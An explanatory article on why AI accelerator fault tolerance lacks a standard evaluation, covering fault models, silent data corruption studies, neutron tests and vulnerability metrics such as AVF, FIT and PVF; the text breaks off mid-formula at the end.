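# Why there is no standard way to evaluate fault tolerance in AI hardware

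## What it means to evaluate fault tolerance in an AI chip

AI accelerators are chips built or adapted to run neural networks. They include graphics processors (GPUs) from companies such as NVIDIA and AMD, Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and the small neural processors in phones. Nearly all of their work is multiplying and adding stored numbers, and the software that uses them normally treats every result as correct. But a few results are wrong, because a manufacturing defect, a worn circuit or a particle of radiation can change a value inside the chip. Engineers call any such defect or disturbance a *fault*, whether or not it affects a result. Fault tolerance is a system's ability to keep producing acceptable results when faults occur. There is no agreed way to measure it in accelerators, so a buyer can find out how fast two rival chips run the same model but has no comparable figure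 for their fault tolerance.

### From a fault to a wrong answer

A fault can cause an *error* inside the machine, and an error can cause a *failure* in the service the user receives. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) defines a hardware error as an incorrect logic value on a signal. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard definition of a failure, a departure of the delivered service from the correct one. Many faults never produce an error, and many errors never produce a failure.

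A toy example makes the gaps visible. Suppose a network sorts pictures into cats and dogs by computing a score for each and choosing the higher. For one picture of a cat, the cat score is 2.5 and the dog score is 2.2. Part of the dog score comes from multiplying an input of 1.0 by a weight (a number the network learned in training) of 0.5. The rest of the network adds 1.7. The chip holds the weight in BF16, a 16-bit number format that Google introduced with its second TPU. As Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026) explain in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, BF16 spends 8 bits on the exponent, which sets the scale of the number, and 7 on the fraction, which sets its finer value. The remaining bit is the sign. Now flip one bit of the weight:

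| Bit that flips | Weight | Dog score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 2.2 | cat |
| lowest fraction bit | 0.5039 | 2.2039 | cat |
| sign bit | −0.5 | 1.2 | cat |
| lowest exponent bit | 1.0 | 2.7 | dog |
| highest exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ | dog |

The flip to 1.0 makes the answer wrong, and a check for absurdly large numbers would miss it because 1.0 is an ordinary weight. The same flip would have been harmless if the cat score had been 3.0. If the input had been 0 instead of 1.0, none of these flips would have mattered, because the product would be zero either way. If the weight had fed the cat score, even a flip to 10³⁸ would have left the answer at "cat". In FP16, an older 16-bit format with 5 exponent bits, flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into 32,768, which still makes the answer wrong here but is smaller than 10³⁸ by a factor of more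 than 10³³. To judge whether a flipped bit is dangerous, an evaluator has to know the bit, the format, the input and the margin of the decision.

In real networks, too, the harm from a flipped bit depends on where it lands. In Meta (2024), one random flip in the first layer of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, drastically altered its output. In a recommendation model, a single flip per inference in the layers closest to the output caused up to 4 wrong answers in 1,000. Flips in that model's embedding tables, which are huge lookup tables, did much less harm. Any one input uses only a few of the entries, and a flip in an unused entry has no effect, just as a flipped weight has no effect when its input is 0. Slides from MIT (2025) report that upwards of 2.5 percent of the bits in a convolutional layer of LeNet, an early and very small image classifier, cause a misclassification when flipped.

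### How long a fault lasts

A *transient* fault is temporary. The usual example is radiation flipping a stored bit, an error that can be corrected by writing a new value to the same place. A *permanent* fault is irreversible physical damage. Engineers commonly simplify it to a *stuck-at fault*, which holds one signal in a circuit at 0 or 1. A stuck-at fault has no effect while the signal's correct value matches the value it is stuck at.

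*Intermittent* faults come and go with operating conditions. Jouppi and colleagues list voltage fluctuations, temperature shifts and particular patterns in the data as triggers. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports how often defective GPUs at the Chinese company ByteDance produced wrong results when engineers exactly replayed workloads that had raised an alarm. Some GPUs produced a wrong result on every replay, while the lowest rate was one in a hundred million replays.

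Authors draw these boundaries differently. Mitra and colleagues treat manufacturing defects as permanent even when their effects are pronounced only at certain voltages, frequencies and temperatures. Meta, in an overview of hardware faults in its data centres, classifies faults that depend on load or temperature as transient. A fault that makes a chip miscalculate only when hot can therefore get any of the three labels, depending on the author.

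### What happens to the program

To find out what a fault did, an experimenter compares the faulty run with a *golden run*, a fault-free execution on the same input. If the outputs are identical, the fault is *masked*. If the program finishes normally but gives a wrong output with no error signal, the result is *silent data corruption* (SDC). An error that the system detects but cannot correct is a *detected unrecoverable error* (DUE), which often ends in a crash. The program may also *hang*, meaning it never finishes.

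Papers also define these categories differently. Zheng and colleagues list crashes separately from DUEs. *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* (2026), a paper on a neural network that selects data for the Belle II physics experiment, counts hangs, crashes and deadlocks as DUEs. It also cites a review of 139 papers on neural network reliability, which found that most of the work looks at SDC and neglects DUEs. A design that turns silent errors into crashes could look excellent in a study that neglects DUEs, even though its users might not rate it so highly.

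The border between masked faults and SDC matters more, because it changes the main reported number. Bolchini, Bosio and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Suite for Resilience Assessment of Deep Learning Models*, call a fault masked only if the network's scores do not change at all, "non-critical" if the scores change but the prediction stays correct, and SDC if the prediction is wrong. Mitra and colleagues count any difference between the application's output and that of an error-free run as SDC. Bolchini and colleagues would therefore call the flip that moved the dog score from 2.2 to 2.2039 non-critical, while Mitra and colleagues' definition makes it an SDC if the program outputs its scores.

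Silent corruption gets most of the attention because the usual protection misses much of it. Memory often has *error-correcting code* (ECC), extra stored bits that let the hardware detect and repair flipped bits. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) notes that the circuits that do the arithmetic lack this protection. While training the Laguna models, engineers found a single machine that was silently corrupting arithmetic. The visible symptom was an abnormally high gradient norm, which measures how large a correction the training step calls for. It peaked at around a million.

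Training is especially exposed to silent data corruption (SDC). A large run keeps tens of thousands of accelerators working in lockstep for weeks. Each step starts from the result of the one before, so one wrong value passes into every later step, according to *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026). Google's report on its first Gemini models, *Gemini* (2023), called SDC events extremely rare but said they could be expected to affect training every week or two at Gemini's scale. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) gave a measured figure. The system automatically repeated any step with suspicious metrics, which was about 0.25 percent of steps, and 6 percent of those repeats turned out to be real hardware corruption. That is about one in every 6,700 training steps, not counting corruption too mild to look suspicious.

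Although Google had access to everything about both runs, an outsider cannot tell from the published figures whether its hardware got better or worse between the two reports. The first figure is the expected number of events per week for a run on the fourth-generation TPU. The second is a share of training steps on the TPU v5p, from a run that used a new detection method and a different model.

### Six choices behind every number

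Faults are too rare on any one chip for most researchers to wait for them. Instead, researchers use *fault injection*, which means deliberately introducing faults in a simulation or on a real chip and observing the effects. The result depends on six choices that the researchers have to make.

1. The fault model, meaning the simplified description of a fault that the experiment uses. It might be one flipped bit, or 128, or a stuck signal.
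2. The place of injection: a logic gate, a register, an instruction's result, a weight.
3. The chip, with its particular circuits and protections.
4. The software and the workload, including the trained model, its number format and its input data.
5. The criterion of failure. Ruospo, Sanchez and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Deep Learning Resilience Assessment Methodologies*, ask whether a classifier whose accuracy drops from 90 to 88 percent because of a fault has failed or is merely a little degraded. Neither answer is wrong.
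6. The reported measure, for instance the share of injected faults that do harm, or the number of failures per billion hours of operation.

Meta's result of 4 wrong answers in 1,000 depends heavily on the choices in this list. The fault model was one random bit flip per inference, injected into the stored parameters of an open-source recommendation model. The measure was the probability of an incorrect output given the corruption, and Meta leaves the definition of "incorrect" to whoever applies the method. Changing only the fault model, from 1 flip to 128, raised the figure for the same layers from 0.4 percent to 40 percent. The result doesn't include the third choice on the list. The 0.4 percent describes a model and can't be used to rank two chips.

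Sometimes a conversion can fill the gap. For faults of this one kind:

P(wrong answer) = P(the chip corrupts a parameter) × P(wrong answer, given a corrupted parameter)

If a chip flipped a bit in those layers once in every million inferences, the product would be 0.000001 × 0.004, or 4 wrong answers per billion inferences. If a second chip had ECC on its parameter memory, the rate of uncorrected single flips would be almost zero, and the 0.4 percent would hardly matter. The second chip could still have faults in its arithmetic circuits, which the experiment did not test.

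Other pairs of results cannot be converted by a fixed factor. Ruospo and colleagues note that one processing element in a modern accelerator performs the calculations of many artificial neurons, so a single fault there makes many neurons faulty at once. The pattern of damage depends on how the chip divides the work, so a result for one flipped weight cannot be scaled to give a result for one broken multiplier. Two evaluations are comparable when their six choices match, or when somebody knows how to convert the ones that differ. Otherwise, one result may be lower only because its test was less severe.

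### Testing a design and testing a chip

Evaluating a chip's fault tolerance can mean two things. *Design evaluation* measures how often faults spoil the result on a given type of chip, assuming that faults will occur. *Device screening* checks whether an individual unit in the rack is defective. A good result on one does not imply a good result on the other.

Screening chips for defects and evaluating a chip design require different tests. A good screening test provokes an error by any means available, including extreme data and voltages if they help, and a single wrong output is enough to reject the chip. A good design evaluation runs typical workloads in realistic proportions. Zheng and colleagues found that the usual synthetic stress tests missed more than 60 percent of ByteDance's defective GPUs, so they replayed the exact training workload and data that had triggered the alarm. This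 method is excellent for screening but would not work for evaluating a design, because engineers choose the workload based on the fact that it has already failed.

Existing chip-testing tools also transfer poorly to evaluating fault tolerance. Ruospo and colleagues observe that commercial fault-injection software is mainly used to grade the tests manufacturers run at the end of production, and that using it to assess a neural network takes enormous time and effort. The software grades a test by its coverage, the share of modelled faults that a set of test patterns detects. Even high coverage does not indicate how many of those faults would make the network misclassify an image.

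Design studies often use the stuck-at fault, and Ruospo and colleagues defend it as good enough for investigating fault tolerance at the application level. Mitra and colleagues, in a Google paper on finding defective chips, call it "grossly inaccurate". They cite an estimate that, for one class of defects, over 90 percent of detections cannot be explained by the fault metric on which the test patterns are based, so the tests caught those chips largely by luck. By Google's count, at least ten times as many defective chips pass manufacturing tests as industry targets allow.

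To work out which parts of a design most need protection, an engineer has to know what real defects do to the logic, but Mitra and colleagues say that no accurate fault model of this kind exists for manufacturing defects. Researchers have used hardware to validate models of radiation-induced flips in a chip's storage cells. Evaluations of a design against radiation are therefore much better supported than evaluations against defects, even though defective GPUs caused most of the SDC incidents at ByteDance.

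### What speed has and resilience lacks

Meta runs NVIDIA GPUs, AMD GPUs and its own accelerators side by side, partly so that it can buy whichever is most economical. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) could therefore report that AMD's MI350X reaches 101 percent of the training throughput of NVIDIA's B200, averaged over a representative set of Meta's production models. The paper's table of specifications compares the chips on arithmetic speed, memory, bandwidth, cooling and power, but not on resilience to faults.

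There are also shared public benchmarks for speed, chiefly MLPerf, which sets common tasks, accuracy targets and reporting rules. Comparison is still not easy. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), a survey of the field, warns that results change with software versions, compiler settings and measurement methods. The results of a resilience test depend on all of these and also on the fault itself.

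Researchers who study resilience say they have no equivalent. Bolchini and colleagues write that comparing published results is crucial and that "reference models are missing". In a shorter paper, *A Benchmark Suite to Evaluate DNN's Resilience*, they call comparisons between existing studies unfair and biased because each research group uses its own implementation. Meta proposed its parameter measure as a standard in 2024, and Bolchini and colleagues have published a suite of 16 trained image networks with lists of faults to inject. Both proposals inject faults into the network's numbers in software, and neither specifies which chip to use.

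## How faults are modelled, and how far the models match real errors

The fault model is the first of the six choices behind a fault-tolerance result. Every fault model is a simplification, because nobody can simulate the physics of a worn wire or a particle strike across billions of transistors while a neural network runs. Each of the four common models describes some physical cause reasonably well, but researchers also apply them to causes they don't fit.

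### Four fault models and what they stand for

A single bit flip is the easiest fault to inject. The experimenter picks one bit, inverts it and lets the program continue. This models a particle of radiation disturbing a storage cell, and it is close to what physically happens in an ordinary memory cell. The model leaves out errors that begin in the circuits that compute or schedule work. The flip also happens only once, while a worn multiplier can go wrong again on the next calculation.

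An experimenter can also give every bit the same small, independent chance of flipping, called the *bit error rate*, instead of choosing one bit to flip. The usual physical cause of such errors is low voltage. Running a chip below its normal voltage saves energy, but it slows the circuits, so some results are not ready in time. *ReaLM* (2025), on language models, and *DRIFT* (2026), on the diffusion models that generate images, both represent these errors by flipping random bits in the 32-bit sums that matrix multiplication produces. *DRIFT* calls this the "widely-adopted uniform random bit-flip model". A circuit simulation supplies the error rate for each voltage.

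Because the flips are independent, two rarely land in the same result at low error rates, so the model amounts to single flips scattered over many results. Suppose the bit error rate is one in a million. A 32-bit result then has about a 32-in-a-million chance of being wrong. There are 496 ways to choose two bits out of 32, so the chance of two wrong bits in the same result is about 496 in a trillion. Only about one wrong result in 65,000 therefore has more than one wrong bit.

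Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, chose a much harsher fault. In 1 percent of training steps, they flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 values. The number four is arbitrary, which does little harm because they wanted to compare parts of a language model under the same fault. But nobody could use the size of the damage to predict what a real chip would do.

A stuck-at fault represents permanent damage. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) lists three origins: manufacturing defects that testing misses, weak structures that fail early in a chip's life, and wear. A stuck-at fault does not depend on timing, so the same inputs produce the same wrong output every time. Real defects are often less regular than the model implies. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) repeated one matrix multiplication 920,000 times on a defective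 GPU at ByteDance. Where the correct value was about −8.6 × 10²⁰, the GPU occasionally returned something close to zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. All the faults they found in production were permanent, in the sense that they recurred on the same GPUs, but none appeared on every run.

A *delay fault*, or timing fault, is a correct signal that arrives too late. A chip captures its results at each tick of a clock, and a slow circuit may not have finished by then. Tyagi and colleagues attribute small delays to partly degraded transistors and wires, and note that the resulting errors tend to appear only at certain voltages or frequencies. Delay faults therefore fit intermittent errors much better than stuck signals do. Ageing GPUs may also develop delay faults. According to Zheng and colleagues, the vendor's analysis of ByteDance's defective GPUs pointed to drifting electrical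 resistance, which would be more likely to slow a signal than hold it at 0 or 1.

Delay faults hit some bits more than others. In binary addition, for example, carries take time to reach the higher bits. To add 7 and 1 in four bits (0111 + 0001), the circuit has to pass a carry from the lowest bit to the highest, which gives 1000, or 8. If the clock ticks before the last carry arrives, the top bit stays at 0 and the chip stores 0000. Adding 8 and 1 needs no carry, so the same slow circuit gives the right answer, 9.

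Circuit simulations show this pattern at a larger scale. *CREATE* (2026), on AI systems that control robots, analyses the timing of an array of 8-bit multipliers with 24-bit adders and finds that the high bits failed most often. *Adapting DNNs to Embrace Voltage Scaling Induced Errors via Accumulation-Aware Quantization* (2026) also reports that errors were concentrated in the high bits. With more variation between the simulated transistors, errors also appeared in lower bits, starting from the 12th. A uniform bit error rate, the usual stand-in for timing errors, assumes that every bit has the same chance of error.

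### One flip in two number formats

How much a flipped bit changes a number depends on the number format and the bit's position. FP32, the standard 32-bit format, has one sign bit and 8 exponent bits, like BF16, but 23 fraction bits instead of 7. Both formats store 0.75 as 1.5 × 2⁻¹.

| Bit that flips | Result in FP32 | Result in BF16 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| highest exponent bit | about 2.55 × 10³⁸ | about 2.55 × 10³⁸ |
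| second-highest exponent bit | about 4.1 × 10⁻²⁰ | about 4.1 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| lowest fraction bit | about 0.75000006 | 0.75390625 |

The exponent flips give the same results because the two formats have the same exponent field. The fraction flip causes an error 65,536 times as large in BF16, though that error is still only half a percent.

Xia and colleagues give the general rule for exponent flips. Flipping exponent bit *j*, counting from 0 at the low end, multiplies the number by 2 to the power 2ʲ if the bit was 0 and divides it by the same factor if the bit was 1. For the highest bit, *j* is 7 and the factor is 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. That bit is 0 in 0.75, so flipping it makes the number enormous, but it is 1 in 3.0, so the same flip shrinks the number to almost zero. The rule holds only when the result is an ordinary number. Flipping the highest exponent bit of 1.5, for example, gives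 NaN ("not a number"), the code for an undefined result.

A random bit flip hits the exponent a quarter of the time in FP32 and half the time in BF16, so the same fault model is a harsher test for BF16. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) reports the effects of flipping chosen bits in the results of GPU instructions while language models ran, with 500 trials for each bit position. Flips in the low bits had little effect on accuracy. Flips in bits 16 to 28 caused detected errors in 17 to 33.4 percent of trials and silent corruption in only 0.3 to 1.15 percent. The most sensitive positions were bits 30 and 31, which in an FP32 number are the highest exponent bit and the sign. Uniform flips will therefore make a chip look worse than it is if real faults mostly hit low bits, and better than it is if they mostly hit high bits.

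### Stuck-at faults in a simulated NVIDIA GPU

The most detailed evidence on which bits go wrong in a GPU comes from *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The NVIDIA team simulated a data-centre GPU down to its logic gates and gave it one stuck-at fault at a time. Even with the chip reduced to two streaming multiprocessors, the repeated blocks that do a GPU's computing, the simulations took over three million simulator hours, or about 340 years.

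The simulated GPU ran 63 micro-benchmarks, each a single operation, such as an addition or a matrix multiplication, in one number format and with one kind of generated input. The team sampled possible fault locations across the multiprocessor's logic and discarded those that a benchmark's inputs could not exercise. In one typical benchmark, this reduced the candidates from 6,925 to 1,507. The team then compared the output memory bit by bit with that of a fault-free run. About 25,000 combinations of benchmark and fault ended in silent corruption, and another 28,000 in a detected error or a hang.

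The silent cases contained about 600 million wrong values:

| Kind of wrong value | Share of wrong values |
|---|---|
| zero in every bit | 50.68% |
| some other ordinary number | 48.31% |
| infinity, positive or negative | 0.62% |
| NaN | 0.39% |

NaN and infinity together made up 1.01 percent of the wrong values. Training software often checks for these two values to detect problems, and such a check would have missed the other 99 percent.

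The check could have caught more than 1 percent of the faults, because a single NaN would trip it and the average silent case produced about 24,000 wrong values. The percentages also give most weight to the faults that corrupt the most output. Faults in the control logic, which schedules the GPU's work, often corrupted 20 to 75 percent of a multiprocessor's output. Faults in the arithmetic units typically corrupted far less, although these units take up most of the chip's area and so contain most of the possible fault locations.

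The zeros are also partly an artifact of the experiment. The output memory initially held zeros, and a control fault can stop the GPU from overwriting them. In a real training job, the same memory might hold numbers from an earlier calculation, so a fault that counts as a zero in this study could instead leave an old but plausible value.

Whichever part of the chip was faulty, single-bit flips made up at most 40 percent of the wrong values that were neither zero nor special. Independent flips would need a bit error rate of about 5 percent to produce so many multi-bit errors, and at that rate four out of five output values would be wrong. Flips also became rarer towards the high end of each number and were rarest in the exponent bits, which Tung and colleagues attribute to the exponent's simpler circuits.

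The wrong values also appeared at regular intervals in memory, every 2, 4, 8 or 16 addresses depending on the faulty unit and the data type. A GPU runs its threads in groups of 32, called *warps*, whose members share circuits. Lei and colleagues found a similar pattern on a real defective GPU. In a matrix of 768 by 2,048 numbers, the errors appeared at regular intervals in both directions, mostly in runs of four, and the team traced them to the matrix unit of a single execution unit. A fault model that corrupts randomly chosen elements cannot reproduce this pattern, even if it gets the number of errors right.

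### How far the simulation carries over

Tung and colleagues contrast their figure of under 40 percent with reports that single flips make up 72 to 98 percent of errors on CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary servers. That range comes from *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which examined 27 defective processors from Alibaba's data centres in detail. The share varies by data type and covers only errors with a recurring pattern, meaning that the same set of bits was wrong in more than 5 percent of the wrong results for one test on one processor. It excludes errors that flipped a different set of bits each time. Those may well include many multi-bit errors, so the true gap between CPUs and GPUs could be smaller. Wang and colleagues concluded that flips were correlated and that models that assume independent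 flips needed improvement.

The NVIDIA study is narrower than its size suggests. It covers only stuck-at faults, because commercial simulators generally do not support more accurate models such as small delays. The chip had two multiprocessors, and the paper does not name the product, so an outsider can't check the result against a particular GPU. The benchmarks were single operations rather than neural networks. The results include no BF16 outputs, because the GPU stores the results of BF16 calculations in FP32.

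Modelling only stuck-at faults would matter less if other defects caused similar errors. Tung and colleagues argue that they mostly do, because an error from a delay fault in the same place travels along the same paths through the logic and should therefore affect the output similarly. The timing simulations cast doubt on this, since most of their errors were in the high bits, where stuck-at faults produced the fewest. But those simulations used the integer adders of specialised accelerators, which differ from a GPU's floating-point circuits. Wang and colleagues found that errors in real CPUs were rarely in the highest bits, for both integers and floating-point numbers, which gives some support to the stuck-at pattern, though CPUs are a different kind of chip.

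Real defective GPUs also differ from one another. Zheng and colleagues ran the same FP32 matrix multiplication on three defective GPUs and found that the number of wrong bits and the size of the error depended on the device and the range of the inputs. The errors stayed below 0.001 on one GPU but were very large on others. An average over all faults, such as the one in the NVIDIA study, may not describe any individual defective GPU.

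### What neutrons do to a GPU

The main argument for modelling faults as single bit flips is that radiation causes transient faults, which the NVIDIA simulation did not cover. Single flips do occur in real hardware. Lei and colleagues found one in a defective GPU's memory that ECC had failed to catch. The single flip would be a reasonable model if radiation were the main concern and its effects stayed within one number.

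Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether the effects stay within one number. They placed two NVIDIA GPUs, a Tesla K40 and a newer Tesla V100, in neutron beams in Britain and the United States. The exposure was equivalent to more than 380,000 years of normal operation. They kept errors below one per 1,000 program runs so that two particles would hardly ever affect the same run.

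In most of the matrix multiplications that went wrong, a single particle had corrupted several output elements. Some errors lay along a row or column, and others filled a rectangular block. The blocks came from faults in scheduling or synchronising threads, which can corrupt everything a multiprocessor was working on.

ECC increased the share of silent errors that did harm, because it mainly removed harmless ones. It corrected flips in registers and caches, which usually damage a single element or a line, but did not prevent corrupted blocks. In tests of YOLOv1, an object-detection network, on the K40, the share of silent errors that changed what the network detected was 8 percent with ECC off and 61 percent with ECC on. An evaluation that injects single flips into ECC-protected memory therefore tests the errors that the hardware already handles best.

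The researchers then tried to reproduce the beam's effects in software, with a tool that alters the results of GPU instructions. They used four fault models on YOLOv3, a later version of the network, and injected 2,000 faults of each kind in each number format:

- one flipped bit in one result
- a random value in place of one result
- random values in place of a result in all 32 threads of a warp
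- zeros in place of a result in all 32 threads of a warp

In matrix multiplication, a single bit flip always corrupted exactly one element, unlike in the beam experiment. In YOLOv3, 2.9 percent of single flips caused silent corruption in FP32 and 9.3 percent in FP16. Random values across a warp changed the detections in 50.1 percent of cases in FP32 and 45.7 percent in FP16. With all four kinds of fault combined, the rate of changed detections came close to the beam result, at 8.66 times the rate for single flips alone in FP32 and 3.53 times in FP16.

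There are two reasons to be cautious about the close match with the beam test. Injecting faults for every image in that test would have taken too long, so the team used only images for which a neutron had already changed the detections. Faults may change the detections more easily in these images than in others. The researchers also injected equal numbers of the four kinds of fault, but nobody knows whether neutrons cause them in that proportion. The comparison between single flips and the other fault models is more reliable because all of them used the same images.

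A neutron may flip only one bit in a scheduler, which then corrupts the work of 32 threads, so errors across many threads don't show that neutrons usually flip several bits. A single bit flip can accurately model the fault inside the scheduler but poorly model the resulting error in the network's numbers, where software tools usually inject it.

In the warp experiments, injecting zeros across a warp caused silent corruption in only 4.0 percent of FP32 trials, while injecting random values changed the detections in half of them. If half of all wrong values on real GPUs are zeros, as in the NVIDIA study, a network may tolerate many of them. But if those zeros are old data that the GPU failed to overwrite, the faults could be more harmful, and an experiment that injects zeros would understate the damage.

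### Putting measured errors into software

Tung and colleagues propose a compromise between realism and speed. An experimenter would choose a faulty hardware unit and then draw errors from the statistics that the gate-level simulation produced for that unit. These statistics cover which addresses go wrong, whether the value becomes zero, NaN, infinity or something else, and which bits flip. The injection would run in ordinary software at ordinary speed. Its results would have the same limits as the simulation, which leaves out delay faults.

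A month earlier, in April 2026, Tyagi and colleagues had injected simulated error patterns into language-model training. They gave single-bit flips more weight than multi-bit patterns, whereas most flips in the gate-level study were multi-bit. The two papers share several authors, and both rely on simulations of NVIDIA's own designs.

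## What is measured, and how many faults must be injected

After choosing a fault model, researchers must decide what to count and what to divide it by. Most of the resulting measures look alike because they are percentages, but a percentage of a chip's bits is largely unrelated to a percentage of a network's answers.

### Vulnerability factors

The classic measure for chips is the *architectural vulnerability factor* (AVF), which Mukherjee, Weaver and colleagues defined for ordinary processors in *A Systematic Methodology to Compute the Architectural Vulnerability Factors* (2003). The AVF of a hardware structure, such as a cache, is the probability that a transient fault there will make the program fail. Each bit in each clock cycle is a possible fault site, which counts as 1 if a flip there would spoil the result and 0 otherwise. The AVF is the average over all sites.

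An 8-bit register in a program that runs for 10 cycles has 80 fault sites, one for each bit in each cycle. Suppose the program writes a number to the register at the end of cycle 2 and reads it for the last time at the end of cycle 5, and only the upper four bits affect the output. A flip then changes the output only if it occurs in those four bits during cycle 3, 4 or 5. These are 12 of the 80 sites, so the architectural vulnerability factor (AVF) is 15 percent.

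The *software vulnerability factor* (SVF) leaves out the idle time. The experimenter flips a bit in the result of an instruction the program has just executed, so the fault always hits a live value. In the toy program, half the bits in that value matter, so the SVF is 50 percent.

For GPUs, Yang, Papadimitriou and colleagues, in *GPU Reliability Assessment*, calculate the AVF of a structure *h* from the outcomes of their injections:

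AVF(h) = (share of SDCs + share of timeouts + share of DUEs) × (bits in use ÷ all bits of h)

The last factor corrects for a limit of their simulator, which could inject faults only into registers and shared memory that the program was using. For caches, the factor is 1. SVF is the same sum of three outcomes without the correction, as a share of injections into instruction results. To get the AVF of a whole chip, they weight each structure by its size:

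AVF(chip) = sum of [AVF(h) × bits(h)] ÷ sum of bits(h)

Suppose a chip has 2 megabits of registers with an AVF of 10 percent and 48 megabits of cache with an AVF of 1 percent. The chip's AVF is (2 × 10% + 48 × 1%) ÷ 50, or 1.36 percent. This average doesn't show that the registers account for 29 percent of the failures with only 4 percent of the bits.

The "whole chip" sum is also incomplete. Yang and colleagues include five kinds of on-chip storage but leave out the schedulers and arithmetic circuits. In the neutron and gate-level experiments, faults in scheduling logic did some of the worst damage.

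AVF describes faults that occur once. A permanent (hard) fault affects every value that passes through the broken part, so Bower, Hower and colleagues (2006) proposed a separate version for these faults, H-AVF. They combined it with chip area and power use to compare ways of protecting a design.

### Failures per hour and per unit of work

AVF gives the harm per fault without saying how often faults occur. The *failures in time* (FIT) rate includes both. It is the expected number of failures in a billion hours of operation:

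FIT = raw fault rate per bit × number of bits × AVF

The raw rate depends heavily on the kind of storage. *Avoiding Pitfalls in Fault-Injection Based Comparison of Program Susceptibility to Soft Errors* (Schirmeier, Borchert and Spinczyk, 2015) cites three large studies of main memory that found 0.044 to 0.066 FIT per megabit. *FIdelity* (He, Balaprakash and Li, 2020) assumes 600 FIT per megabyte, or 75 per megabit, for flip-flops, the one-bit cells that hold values inside a chip's logic. That is more than a thousand times the main-memory rate. A chip-wide AVF weighted only by bit count treats both kinds of bit as equally likely to flip, so a FIT calculation has to handle them separately.

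He and colleagues replace the AVF with a more detailed product. For each layer of the network and each category of flip-flop, they multiply three things:

- the category's share of all flip-flops
- the probability that a flip-flop in it is active
- the probability that a fault in an active one causes a failure

The paper adds up the categories and averages the layers, weighting each by its running time. It calls AVF inapplicable to accelerators because the usual way of calculating AVF without fault injection relies on the structure of ordinary processors. The product in the paper's formula nevertheless serves the same purpose as AVF.

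The team estimated that flip-flop faults would cause failures at a rate of 9.5 FIT in NVDLA, an open-source NVIDIA accelerator, when the chip ran an object-detection network. At that rate, one chip would fail about once in 105 million hours, and a fleet of 100,000 would have a failure about every 44 days.

The choice between AVF, FIT and failures per unit of work can change which chip looks better. All figures in this example are invented:

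| | Chip A | Chip B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw fault rate per megabit | 200 FIT | 200 FIT |
| Unprotected memory | 100 megabits | 1,000 megabits |
| AVF | 10% | 2% |
| Failures per billion hours | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Inferences per hour | 1 million | 4 million |
| Failures per trillion inferences | 2 | 1 |

B has the lower AVF, but it has ten times as much memory for faults to hit, so it fails twice as often per hour. It also runs four times as many inferences per hour, so it fails half as often per inference. B therefore ranks better by AVF and by failures per inference, but worse by failures per hour.

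Which row of the table to use depends on the buyer. A car needs one chip for as long as the engine runs, so if chip A is fast enough, choosing chip B only adds failures. A data centre that has to serve 4 million inferences an hour needs either four of chip A, with a combined 8,000 FIT, or one of chip B, with 4,000 FIT.

AVF is also easy to improve without making the chip safer. If a designer doubles a chip's memory and the program never touches the new half, flips there are harmless, so the AVF halves while the number of failures stays the same. Schirmeier and colleagues object to a similar measure in software research, the probability that a program survives a given fault. Protective code often makes a program run longer or use more memory, which exposes it to more faults. They argue that researchers should compare programs by absolute numbers of failures rather than by this probability.

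The FIT rate used by He and colleagues combines wrong answers and system failures, so a chip that usually crashes can have the same rate as one that usually gives wrong answers silently. Splitting the AVF by outcome gives a separate FIT rate for each. The formula also assumes that faults occur at random and at a steady rate. If a few defective GPUs in a fleet fail repeatedly and the rest rarely fail, the average rate is too low for the defective GPUs and too high for the others.

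### Measures taken from the network

Jiao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *PVF*, explain how Meta arrived at its figure of 4 wrong answers in 1,000. The *parameter vulnerability factor* (PVF) is the probability that a corrupted parameter will make the model's output wrong. The experimenter picks one part of a trained model, flips a random bit in it, runs the model on an input and repeats this N times with different faults and inputs. If D outputs turn from right to wrong, then

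PVF = D ÷ N

For each part of the recommendation model, N was 1 million.

PVF is calculated on the assumption that a fault has already hit the part under test. This makes small parts look more vulnerable, relative to large ones, than they would be under random faults. The smallest embedding table has only 48 weights, so a flip there has a good chance of landing on an entry that the input uses, but a random fault would rarely hit such a small table. Jiao and colleagues point out this effect themselves.

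The effect is large. The layers closest to the output, which produced the 0.4 percent, have 320,001 parameters, while the embedding tables have about 540 million. If flips were equally likely to land anywhere in the model, only about one in 1,700 would hit those layers. Fewer than ten flips in a million would then cause a wrong answer, compared with 4,000 in a million when all flips are aimed at those layers. An engineer deciding which parameters to put in protected memory needs the rate for those layers, but someone estimating how often the service fails needs the rate for the whole model.

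The abbreviation PVF is also ambiguous. *ENFOR-SA* (Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) uses it for "program vulnerability factor", the share of harmful results after bit flips in a network's software variables.

Other studies report lost accuracy. The *relative accuracy loss* is

(fault-free accuracy − accuracy with the fault) ÷ fault-free accuracy

so a fall from 80 to 76 percent is a relative loss of 5 percent.

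Tyagi, Gan and colleagues (2022), in *Thales*, propose a more careful version, which they call *resiliency accuracy* (RA). It is the accuracy to expect from a network given that a transient fault has occurred:

RA = sum over all fault sites j of p(j) × A(j)

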